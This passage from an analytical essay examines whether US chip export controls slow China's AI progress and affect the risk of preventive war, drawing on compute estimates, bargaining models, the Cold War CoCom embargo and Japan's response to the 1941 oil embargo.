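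So far there is little sign of such a concentration of computing power built on Chinese chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But this compares single sites, and China could link several together.

### Less compute and weaker AI

By most measures, Chinese AI models trail American ones by much less than one would expect from a sixfold gap in compute. Stanford's AI Index found American models ahead by between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. By March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 on Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer, and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model about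 56 per cent of the time.

That ranking measures performance on everyday questions more than on the hardest work, so it may understate the American lead. But in August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also judged Chinese models to be at parity with those of the G7 and its partners, even though those countries dominated chips and cloud computing. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) notes that the model drew attention for approaching the best American systems with comparatively limited computing resources.

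Kimi K3 is weaker evidence against the theory behind the controls if Moonshot had more help than it admitted. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of using banned chips in Thailand and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a more capable one, which lets a developer copy abilities for much less than they cost to create. *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

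Efficiency is the rival explanation. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, DeepSeek had used new techniques to cut the cost of training and running its models, and some observers concluded that leading AI no longer required vast amounts of hardware. The Cipher Brief has since cited DeepSeek to argue that controls may encourage innovation that defeats them.

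It matters which explanation is right, because a developer that relies on distillation can come close to the leader but will struggle to overtake it, and the leader can slow it down by guarding access to its models. A developer that has found better methods may overtake the leader, and chip controls would do less to stop it. Distillation and better methods probably both played a part, since a company short of compute has good reason to copy and to economise.

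Events in late 2026 are a better test than the rankings because Chinese companies had fewer chips available and less opportunity to copy American models through distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model. One source partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

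A longer interval between releases delays a company's progress by less than the added time. Suppose each new Moonshot model is four months behind the best American one when it comes out, then falls further behind until the next release. If Moonshot released a model every six months, it would be seven months behind on average. With yearly releases, it would average ten months behind and reach sixteen just before each release. Doubling the interval would therefore add three months to the average lag, or more if each new model also came out more than four months behind.

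These reports are weak evidence because they come from a few anonymous people, a week after the rule took effect, and describe expectations rather than results. Z.AI has since released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months, and likewise attributes the pressure to both export controls and the crackdown on distillation. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay is due to chips.

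### Does compute decide who leads?

American officials often describe the chain from chips to AI to power as if each step were certain. When the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network, the federal prosecutor in Houston said that "the country that controls these chips will control AI technology" and would also control the future. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, more cautiously calls compute the likely decisive factor and says that the American advantage will last only if policy preserves it. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party traces a similar path, from China's weak chipmaking equipment to weaker chips, dependence on foreign cloud services and lagging models.

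The best argument on this side is that compute is useful for more than training a single model. Researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to more efficient methods, and companies need it to serve customers. If two countries had equally good models but one had six times as much compute, that country could do more work with them. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, although lower prices and weaker demand may explain much of the gap.

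Compute would matter still more if AI systems could design their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, because a country could then add AI researchers by adding chips. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has a limited window, perhaps of months, to use its lead in compute this way. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others consider self-improvement another step in the normal development of AI. They argue that tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Both companies have a commercial interest in the debate, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

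Critics who emphasise efficiency are right that a fixed amount of compute yields more capability each year. But American companies can use efficient methods too, so these methods do not by themselves close the gap. They let China reach the same abilities later with less compute. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year and that China's compute doubles every year. A country with a sixth of the leader's compute would then reach each ability one year after the leader. With a twelfth, it would take about 17 months. On these assumptions, doubling the gap delays China by another five months, though copying could reduce that extra delay.

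Other critics say that power comes from using AI widely rather than from owning the best model. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy, which all help a country use AI. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the rivalry as a test of whole economic and political systems. The ChinaTechNews commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) argues that closing gaps in the controls would not fix America's deeper competitiveness problems. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

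But wide use of a model also takes compute. Kimi K3 is free to download, yet most companies would struggle to run a model of that size. In August its developer, Moonshot, was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to offer it on their cloud services for up to 30 per cent of the revenue. Such deals could earn a Chinese company money and influence from American chips, but they would not give China's armed forces any compute of their own.

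The effect on military power is the least certain part of the chain. Today's weapons mostly run on old chips, as Bradford and colleagues pointed out, so a shortage of the newest ones has little effect on the present military balance. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would undo nuclear deterrence. If he is right, a delay in China's AI would barely change its chance of winning a war, however large the compute gap became.

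### Which of the four effects fits

The controls do not appear to have capped China's compute, which is still growing and would probably grow through 2027 even if Chinese companies lost every rented chip. Chinese models have also come closer to American ones since the controls began. A cap would have to be a limit that China could not pass by waiting, but more efficient methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach any given level of ability.

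China's share of the world's compute appears to be falling, which is a sign of a reversal by that measure alone. If only compute counted, the contest formula used earlier would give China a 0.14 chance of winning with a sixfold gap and 0.08 with a twelvefold one. China would still have no motive for preventive war in the running example, because a country whose chances are already so poor loses little by waiting. Powell's test gives a total of about 0.82, well below 1. A steep fall from a stronger position would be more dangerous.

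The controls appear to have slowed China's rise by months rather than years, as measured by what AI models can do. The evidence is mostly indirect, and the strictest rule is too recent to judge. The effect of the lag also depends on whether AI self-improvement will bring a sudden jump in national power, which is disputed. If AI adds to power gradually, a lag of several months spreads China's gains over a longer time. If there is a sudden jump, the lag only postpones China's, and the United States would face the same decision a few months later unless it had gained a decisive lead in the meantime.

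## How long denial lasts

Chip controls remove the motive for a preventive war only if they last as long as the danger does. If they fail earlier, the shift in power resumes and the United States must again decide whether to fight. China is building its own chip industry. The one long precedent for such an embargo, the Western controls on technology for the Soviet bloc, leaked for most of its 45 years.

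### When controls wear off

Export controls that fail may cause a war that would not have happened without them, because they can turn a gradual shift in power into a sudden one. Suppose that without controls a rival's chance of winning would rise by 5 percentage points a round, from 0.4 to 0.7 over six rounds. With the running example's other figures, Powell's test gives 0.48 + 0.735 × 0.56 = 0.89, so the two states can reach a deal. Now suppose that controls hold the rival at 0.4 for those six rounds while it builds its own chip factories, which then make the controls useless all at once. The rival's chance jumps from 0.4 to 0.7 in a single round, the total is 1.01, and the declining state attacks.

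If leaders are more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99, the gradual climb also fails the test, with a value just over 1, so the controls would only have delayed war.

A denier could avoid the jump by easing the controls before they failed. If it let the rival reach 0.5 while the factories were still under construction, the remaining jump to 0.7 would give a total of 0.93, which leaves room for a deal. But a government that wants the largest possible lead is unlikely to sell chips to a rival that is about to stop needing them.

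Smuggling and more efficient software weaken export controls gradually, so the power shift returns gradually too. A breakthrough in chipmaking could bring it back faster, though a country would still need years to build a new factory and more years to accumulate a large stock of chips.

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, recommends in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The options include bombing Chinese data centres if China is about to develop AGI first, according to Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026).

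### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members, most of the NATO countries and Japan, never signed a treaty, partly because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Officials met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of technologies that no member would sell to the Soviet bloc, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. A member could ask for an exception to sell a listed item by showing that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach an army. A related body applied controls to China. CoCom disbanded in 1994.

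*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, *Texas National Security Review*) offers the fullest comparison of CoCom with today's controls and collects several estimates of what CoCom achieved. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The economist Philip Hanson concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it delayed Soviet progress. The Defense Department later calculated from a Soviet defector's papers that theft and smuggling had reduced the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

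Mountain's estimate of the American lead in 1978 is less than half the Defense Department's later estimate for about the same time, perhaps because one concerned electronics generally and the other microelectronics. Both estimates came from officials with a stake in the controls. If the later one is roughly right, the Soviet Union covered about sixteen years of American progress in ten, so most of a long lead can disappear within a decade under a leaky embargo.

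Soviet espionage did much to weaken the controls. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents around the world were trying to steal technology, and the CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had. The members also weakened the controls by requesting thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

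One country's sale often led to another's. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine had refused Soviet requests for advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. It then supplied the machines together with Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers, which NATO found much harder to track. American intelligence discovered the propellers in 1987. France defended its own sales partly by arguing that CoCom "did not work very well".

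Washington's attempts to tighten the embargo also caused disputes with its allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European firms supplying a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the firms to ignore the sanctions and honour their contracts.

Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy held back Soviet technology more than CoCom did. Factory managers had quotas to meet and gained little by adopting new methods. Engineers who copied a Western plant found that the technology had advanced by the time they finished. At one chemical plant, Soviet managers made the British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify which way to turn the valve, how many times and with how many hands.

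Historians disagree about CoCom's effect because the embargo and the failings of Soviet planning operated at the same time, so their effects cannot be observed separately. The two may also have reinforced each other, because a country that is bad at copying depends more on imports and is hurt more by losing them. If so, Hanson could be right that the embargo mattered, and Lind and Mastanduno could also be right that it would do less to a more capable country.

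### What is harder with China

According to Lind and Mastanduno, CoCom operated under better conditions than today's controls do. The Soviet Union was a direct military threat to nearly every member, whereas China poses no such threat to the Netherlands or Germany. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding minerals such as gallium and germanium, which the Soviet Union could not do on a comparable scale.

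CoCom's rules applied to all its members at once. Today the United States negotiates with one government at a time, and Chinese firms have stockpiled chips, chemicals and lithography machines after it announced its restrictions but before its partners announced theirs.

Lind and Mastanduno also expect the list of controlled goods to keep growing, as CoCom's did. Officials find it hard to separate civilian from military technology, politicians compete to look tough, and each crisis brings demands for new restrictions. A longer list is harder to enforce and gives allied firms more reason to remove American parts from their products. When Washington tightened its rules on satellite technology, American companies' share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005.

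The supply of the most important equipment, however, is unusually concentrated. The Soviets could get milling machines from France, Japan or Norway, but only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and one government can stop it from exporting them. Lind and Mastanduno accept that semiconductors are close to ideal for an embargo, but they argue that even here controls work best at first, before the target has adapted, and that China adapts far better than the Soviet Union did. Solar panels and batteries are evidence of China's ability to adapt, since Chinese firms absorbed foreign technology in both industries and now dominate the world market.

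### China's chip industry at the end of 2026

Lithography is the main bottleneck. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China has never been able to buy them. Its leading contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), relies on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these, called immersion machines, print the features of a 28-nanometre chip in one exposure. A factory can also use them to make more advanced 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and produces more defects. SMIC has used this method to make Huawei's Ascend AI processors and even some 5-nanometre chips.

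SMIC cannot make enough AI chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls this a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. *华为43%，寒武11%*, a Chinese analysis published by TMTPost in July, puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 43 per cent and that of its competitor Cambricon at 11 per cent. That leaves less than half for all other companies.

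Output also depends on yield, the share of chips that work. Lind and Mastanduno report that SMIC's yield is much lower than that of Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract manufacturer. A factory that raised its yield from 30 to 60 per cent would double its output without buying more machines. Chinese supply could therefore grow faster than the number of machines, and companies usually keep their yields secret.

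China's AI chips remain well behind Nvidia's. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gives estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C runs language models at 60 to 70 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a design from 2022. In the low-precision arithmetic that newer models use, the 910C has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300. Huawei expects its next processor in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, and plans a new one every year until 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma Tong, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. But a faster design schedule does not help much if SMIC cannot make the chips in quantity.

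AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. The Chinese memory maker CXMT announced in September 2026 that it was mass-producing a new generation of memory. The two chips it presented were low-power memory used mainly in phones and laptops, so they are only indirect evidence that it can supply memory for AI processors.

China has made the most surprising progress with DUV machines. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not produce immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) recounts that a month later The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass production, and ASML's shares fell by more than 7 per cent in a day. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026)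 named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology and said that chip factories were testing the first five machines it had delivered.

The forecast may still be right, because five machines on trial do not amount to commercial-scale production. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares China's output of five lithography machines a year with ASML's 130. If China's output doubled every year, it would reach 130 in about 2031, and the machines would also have to be as reliable as ASML's.

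EUV is further off. Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed in October that China was developing its own EUV technology (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). But James reports that the Chinese prototype had made no chips by August, and Jo was still sceptical in late October (*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, 2026). Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but that people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took many years to get from its first prototypes to machines that factories could use around the clock.

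None of these dates would give China an equal supply of advanced chips before 2030. The United States is also well ahead in compute in Rhodium Group's scenarios for that year. Observers quoted in Ma Jingjing's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (*Global Times*, 2026) expect much greater breakthroughs within three years but do not say when China will catch up. SMIC's record revenue of $3.19 billion that quarter is weak evidence for their view, because the company attributed the unexpected growth to controller chips, specialty memory and similar products rather than to leading AI processors.

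The power shift will therefore probably return gradually during the 2030s rather than suddenly in the next few years. This forecast is most likely to be wrong if yields improve rapidly or an EUV machine works sooner than expected.

### How much of this the controls caused

The controls probably did more to redirect and enlarge China's investment in chips than to create it, and any investment they prompted shortened how long they can stay effective. China set up its national semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014, eight years before the broad American controls. But the fund's third phase, launched in 2024 with about $50 billion, is roughly as large as the first two together, and Lind and Mastanduno note that it concentrates on lithography and chip-design software, where the controls hurt most. Huawei has also hired former employees of ASML and other foreign toolmakers for a research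 centre with 30,000 staff.

The controls' effect on demand is easier to see. Before them, Chinese technology companies had little reason to buy inferior local processors. Hart reports that large companies switched to domestic suppliers after the controls tightened, and that revenue at one supplier, Biren Technology, rose by nearly 2,000 per cent in a year, to $183.9 million for the first half of 2026. The percentage is so large partly because Biren started from about $9 million. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat both to geopolitics and to China's drive for self-reliance. Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia chips also sent customers to local firms.

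Lind and Mastanduno agree that scarcity makes Chinese companies innovate, and suggest that controls may even speed up China's technological progress overall. But they do not measure how fast China would have progressed with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories were short of compute because of both the controls and a lack of capital, which suggests that scarcity still hurts them more than it helps.

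Controls may be worth having even if they speed up substitution. Suppose China would have become self-sufficient in 2040 without them but does so in 2032 because of them. The United States then restricts China's compute from 2022 to 2032 but gives up the next eight years, when China would still have depended on American chips. This is a good exchange if AI matters more before 2032 than afterwards.

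### Hidden investment and war on suspicion

Controls also affect what the denier can see. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro criticised models in which power shifts happen by themselves. They argued that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a government chooses to make, such as a nuclear weapons programme. If the other side can see the investment and would rather fight than accept the result, the threat of attack is enough to deter the government from investing, so power does not shift and there is no war.

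War becomes possible when a government can invest in secret. The government may hope to present its rival with a finished weapon, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without proof that a weapon is being built. Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their example, in which the United States attacked a country that turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme.

In the earlier example of an uncertain attacker, being overtaken would do the watching state 100 units of harm, and attacking would do it 20. Suppose that the rival would gain 40 units from a secret programme that succeeded, lose 60 if attacked, and lose another 10 if the attack destroyed a programme it had paid for. If the watching state would detect a programme at least 36 per cent of the time, the rival will be deterred from starting one.

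If the chance of detection is only 30 per cent, deterrence breaks down. The rival would build if the watching state never attacked without evidence, but if the watching state always attacked, the rival would have no reason to build and the attack would be pointless. In equilibrium, both sides are therefore unpredictable, and the rival builds about 26 per cent of the time. When the watching state has found nothing, it still attacks about 41 per cent of the time, and four fifths of those attacks hit a rival that was not building.

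Mistaken attacks are rarer when attacking does more harm to the attacker. If attacking would do the watching state 80 units of harm, it attacks only when it is at least 80 per cent sure that the target is arming, and a fifth of its attacks without evidence are mistaken. This matches one of Debs and Monteiro's less obvious findings, that a state is more likely to attack a target that is not arming when preventive war is more effective.

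Chip denial can push a rival towards secrecy. When Chinese companies bought their processors openly from Nvidia, the United States could learn a great deal from the company's sales records. It now has to estimate how many chips smugglers have brought in, how many SMIC makes and how many of those work. Lind and Mastanduno cite reports that Huawei has built chip facilities under other companies' names to get around American restrictions. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, denial makes war less likely by reducing the size of the possible power shift, but more likely by reducing the chance of detecting it.

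Their model fits chips imperfectly, however. China's investment in semiconductors is public, and the threat of war has not deterred it, because attacking a nuclear-armed state would be too dangerous for the attacker to be a credible response to a new factory. China can still hide how much progress it has made. Large data centres are hard to conceal because they need so much power and cooling, so a state could hide a chip laboratory more easily than the use of its chips on a scale that changed the balance of power. The danger of war on suspicion would grow if a few hidden chips could produce a decisive AI system, or if covert sabotage offered a way to attack at little risk.

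### The case for buying time

Supporters of denial can accept that it is temporary and still defend it. In an essay on American leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have only a limited time to set the terms of the competition before AI is powerful enough to change the balance of power among nations. It calls the controls "incredibly successful" and wants to keep them at the centre of policy. On this view, a control that stops working in 2032 has served its purpose if the decisive period in AI is over by then.

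The strength of this argument depends on how soon that period is likely to come. The table shows the chance that the period begins before the controls fail, assuming it is equally likely to begin in any year.

| Yearly chance that the decisive period begins | Controls last 5 more years | Controls last 10 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% |

Controls that last only five years can therefore be enough for someone who expects rapid progress. Someone who expects slow progress cannot rely even on controls that last ten years, and should worry more about the controls speeding up China's chip industry.

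But even if the timing works out, the argument is more about keeping the United States safe than about preventing war. If the decisive period comes while China is short of compute, the United States loses its motive for a preventive attack because it has won the race. China then faces the reversal, in which a denied state would rather fight early than late. Chinese leaders who believed the argument would know roughly how long they had to act. The case for buying time is therefore strongest when the time is used for something other than winning the race.

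One such purpose is defence, including the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend. It is meant to keep the country's long-term options open whatever course AI takes, so it does not depend on who reaches AGI first. A delay would give such measures more time to work, but would give China the same time to disperse its data centres and enlarge its nuclear forces. If both sides became harder to disarm, the risk of war would also fall.

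The other purpose is diplomacy. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Time helps diplomacy only if negotiators use it early, because lifting the controls is worth most to China while it cannot make the chips itself. Every improvement at SMIC reduces what Washington could ask for in return.

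The Cold War is the encouraging precedent for delay. The CoCom embargo never stopped the Soviet Union from being a dangerous military rival, but it outlasted the rivalry because the Soviet system collapsed for reasons that had little to do with export controls. A policy of delaying China needs either similar luck or a plan for what to do before the delay ends.

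## Japan's response to the 1941 oil embargo

People who argue that denying a country key goods can drive it to war usually cite Japan, which attacked the United States a little over four months after losing its supply of American oil. The Soviet Union, by contrast, lived under CoCom's embargo for decades without attacking any of the countries that imposed it. The evidence about Japan's motives is better than for most wars, because many of the papers its leaders wrote for their 1941 meetings survive.

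### From loose controls to an embargo

Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, and by 1937 Japan was fighting a full-scale war in China. American pressure built up slowly. The historian Nicholas Mulder said in *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII* that if President Roosevelt had declared that a war was going on, American neutrality law would have cut off arms to China too. So in 1938 Roosevelt asked companies to restrict their sales to Japan voluntarily. Formal controls came after war broke out in Europe. The historian Michael Barnhart said in *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today* that Washington meant these controls to keep strategic goods from Germany and save the goods for Britain and France. The controls hurt Japan most because it was less self-sufficient than Germany.

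The first restrictions on oil, in July 1940, had large loopholes. Charles Yost, a State Department official, calculated in a spring 1941 memorandum, *The Export of Petroleum Products to Japan*, that the department had since licensed 9.2 million barrels of gasoline for Japan, more than twice Japan's normal annual imports before the war. The ban covered only the highest grade of aviation gasoline, and a simple process could bring most of the rest up to aviation quality. Nvidia similarly designed its H20 chip to fall below a technical limit. The department had also licensed 22 million barrels of crude oil, or about 3 million tons, although three quarters of it had not yet been shipped. The loose controls gave Japan a warning that tighter ones might follow and time to stockpile oil.

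Japan also looked for another supplier. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, had the only large oilfields within reach, and from September 1940 Japanese envoys tried to negotiate access. Mulder thinks that a deal might have given Japan as much as 60 per cent of the colony's output, enough for Japan's basic needs, but that the Japanese negotiators asked for too much. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a postwar study written from the Japanese navy's standpoint, adds that the Dutch distrusted Japan as an ally of Germany and had staked their survival on a British victory. The talks failed on 18 June 1941.

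On 2 July an Imperial Conference, a meeting of ministers and commanders in the emperor's presence, decided to occupy southern Indochina, a French colony, partly to put pressure on the Dutch. The policy it adopted said that Japan would not hesitate to go to war with Britain and the United States. The naval study maintains that this was not yet a decision to fight.

On 26 July, *Executive Order 8832* (Roosevelt, 1941) extended to Japan a freeze on foreign assets that already covered several European countries. The White House (1941) said the order brought all trade with Japan under government control, but it did not announce an oil embargo. Time magazine wrote that the president had pointed a loaded economic gun at Japan. A week later, Washington banned exports of oil, including motor fuel and aviation lubricants, to "aggressor countries", according to JACAR's *The US bans oil exports to all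 aggressor countries*, a commentary from Japan's national archives. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also froze Japanese assets, and Japan lost almost nine tenths of its imported oil.

On 6 September another Imperial Conference agreed that Japan would decide on war if it saw no prospect by early October of winning its demands through diplomacy (*Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*). JACAR records that on 12 October Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe and his foreign minister suggested withdrawing troops from China, but the war minister, Hideki Tojo, strongly opposed this. Tojo replaced Konoe within a week. A carrier force left for Hawaii on 26 November, and the government formally decided on war on 1 December.

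### Dwindling oil and growing American forces

Japan imported 90 per cent of its petroleum, most of it from the United States. In June 1941 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported estimates of Japan's oil stocks ranging from 6 million to 10.8 million tons, according to *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024), a post on a naval history blog. A Dutch source put annual consumption at 5 million tons of crude oil and 940,000 tons of gasoline. That is at most about 500,000 tons a month, so the stocks would have lasted at least 12 months on the lower estimate and 22 on the higher.

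The attaché believed the higher estimate, but Japan's own planners made estimates closer to the lower one. In his *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (1941), Teiichi Suzuki said in September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even under the strictest civilian rationing. Fighting would use it up faster. In July, the Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) had estimated that in wartime crude oil would last four to six months, heavy oil six weeks and light oil ten days, excluding the armed forces' existing stocks.

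Suzuki expected that if Japan took the key positions in Southeast Asia within three or four months, some oil would arrive after about six. If he was counting from the start of the war, an attack in December would bring in oil in June, just as the stocks ran out, and an attack in March would leave a gap of two or three months.

Japan's leaders also worried about American rearmament, which would have continued without an embargo. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* (1941), the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, said that oil and other stocks were shrinking "day by day" and that American forces would be difficult to oppose by the second half of 1942. In late October the government and the military command compared going to war at once with waiting until March. *Conclusions Reached After Study of "The Outline for the Execution"* (1941) found diplomatic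 advantages in waiting, because Germany would by then have weakened Britain and the Soviet Union further. But air strength in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies had grown by more than a tenth in two months, and the command thought that a delay until March would rule out an offensive and that the war had to begin by early December. According to the same paper, Japan could not simply seize the Dutch oilfields, because its leaders were sure that Britain and the United States would defend the colony, and because American bases in the Philippines lay beside the route south.

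The bargaining model explains Japan's hurry better than its decision to fight. Japan resembles the denied state in the earlier example of a reversal, which attacks because its chance of winning is about to fall. But in that example, even a state that expects its chance to fall to zero attacks only if its chance today is above 30 per cent. Japan's leaders were not confident of a chance that high. Nagano told the conference that Japan could neither subdue the United States by invasion nor break its will to fight.

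He hoped for something less than victory. Japan would take the resources of Southeast Asia, build a strong defensive position and wait for "the development of the world situation", which in 1941 could easily have meant a German victory in Europe. Leaders may also have considered the alternative to war much worse than a loss of territory. As with the fear of subjugation discussed earlier, a state that finds the peace on offer intolerable may fight at odds that would otherwise deter it.

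### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

*Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), by the political scientist Dale Copeland, builds a general theory around cases like this one. Liberal writers argue that trade makes war less likely because it gives states more to lose, while many realists argue that dependence on imports makes states feel vulnerable and act more aggressively. Copeland thinks either can happen, depending on what leaders expect. A dependent state stays peaceful while it expects trade to continue, because trade is making it stronger. If it expects to be cut off, it foresees its economy and then its military power declining, and war becomes more attractive.

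Copeland gives a numerical example in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), a scholarly debate about the book. A country's economy is worth 100 units without trade and 110 with it. If the country specialises and then loses its trade, its economy falls to 85, because it has given up industries that it now needs. Copeland measures its dependence as the whole difference between 110 and 85. If war would leave the country with the equivalent of 95, it would prefer peace as long as it thought trade had at least a 40 per cent chance of continuing. The current volume of trade doesn't affect this choice, so a state may go to war while trade is flourishing if its leaders expect it to end.

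In Copeland's account, Japan's leaders thought their economy might eventually recover from the loss of oil, but that the United States and the Soviet Union would meanwhile pull ahead. Roosevelt kept the embargo because he expected Japan to use any new oil to attack the Soviet Union, which was struggling to survive the German invasion. Copeland argues that the talks in Washington broke down because Japan would not commit to leaving the Soviet Union alone. If so, this was the kind of commitment problem that can arise when a concession shifts the balance of power, because the oil Japan received in return for its promise would have helped it break that promise.

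### Objections to Copeland's evidence

Patrick Shea, a reviewer in the roundtable, thought that the timing of Japan's attack didn't fit Copeland's theory. If leaders act on expectations, Japan should have attacked before it lost the oil. Shea added that a country cut off from trade can gradually rebuild its old industries and return to 100 units. Copeland replied that states try diplomacy first, and that Japan moved decisively towards war only in late November, after three rounds of talks that year. He added that a country that returned to 100 after five years would still be behind rivals that had by then reached 115 or 130.

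The point about rivals is convincing and matches what Nagano said. Copeland's date is less convincing, because the October paper had already concluded that there was no hope of a quick agreement and that early December was the latest time to attack.

Shea also asked whether the embargo made war any more likely, since Japan would probably have attacked the Soviet Union instead if a deal had restored its oil. Copeland agreed that war was essentially inevitable because Japan was determined to strike either north or south, and said that he was explaining why it fought the Americans rather than the Soviets. This concession greatly weakens the case as an argument against export controls, because it means that the embargo turned an already aggressive state against the country that imposed it.

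Other evidence suggests that an attack on the Soviet Union was less certain than Copeland allows. Japan's July policy provided for an attack only if the German invasion went well. Mulder doubts that Japan's leaders would have considered it a real alternative, because it would not have given them oil.

Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis and war between 1790 and 1991, and found that his theory explained at least part of what happened in 65 per cent of them, or 87 per cent of the 30 in which economic dependence mattered. Benjamin Fordham objected that Copeland's choice of cases leaves out great powers that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. Copeland answered that he had included several cases that did not support him, but this does not meet the objection. A government considering an embargo needs to know how often a fear of losing trade leads to war, and studying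 wars shows only how often that fear preceded them. The Soviet Union under CoCom and Iran in the 1980s did not attack the countries that were denying them technology.

### How much the embargo explains

Japan's expansion began long before the embargo and caused it. According to Barnhart, the Japanese army concluded after the First World War that Germany had lost because it depended on imports, so the army wanted an empire that would supply everything Japan needed. The war in China defeated this purpose by using up Japan's reserves and antagonising its main supplier. The naval study concedes that the occupation of southern Indochina did nothing to secure Dutch oil and prompted the American embargo. Richard Maass, another reviewer of Copeland's book, observed that in Japan's case a fear of decline is hard to distinguish from a desire to grow.

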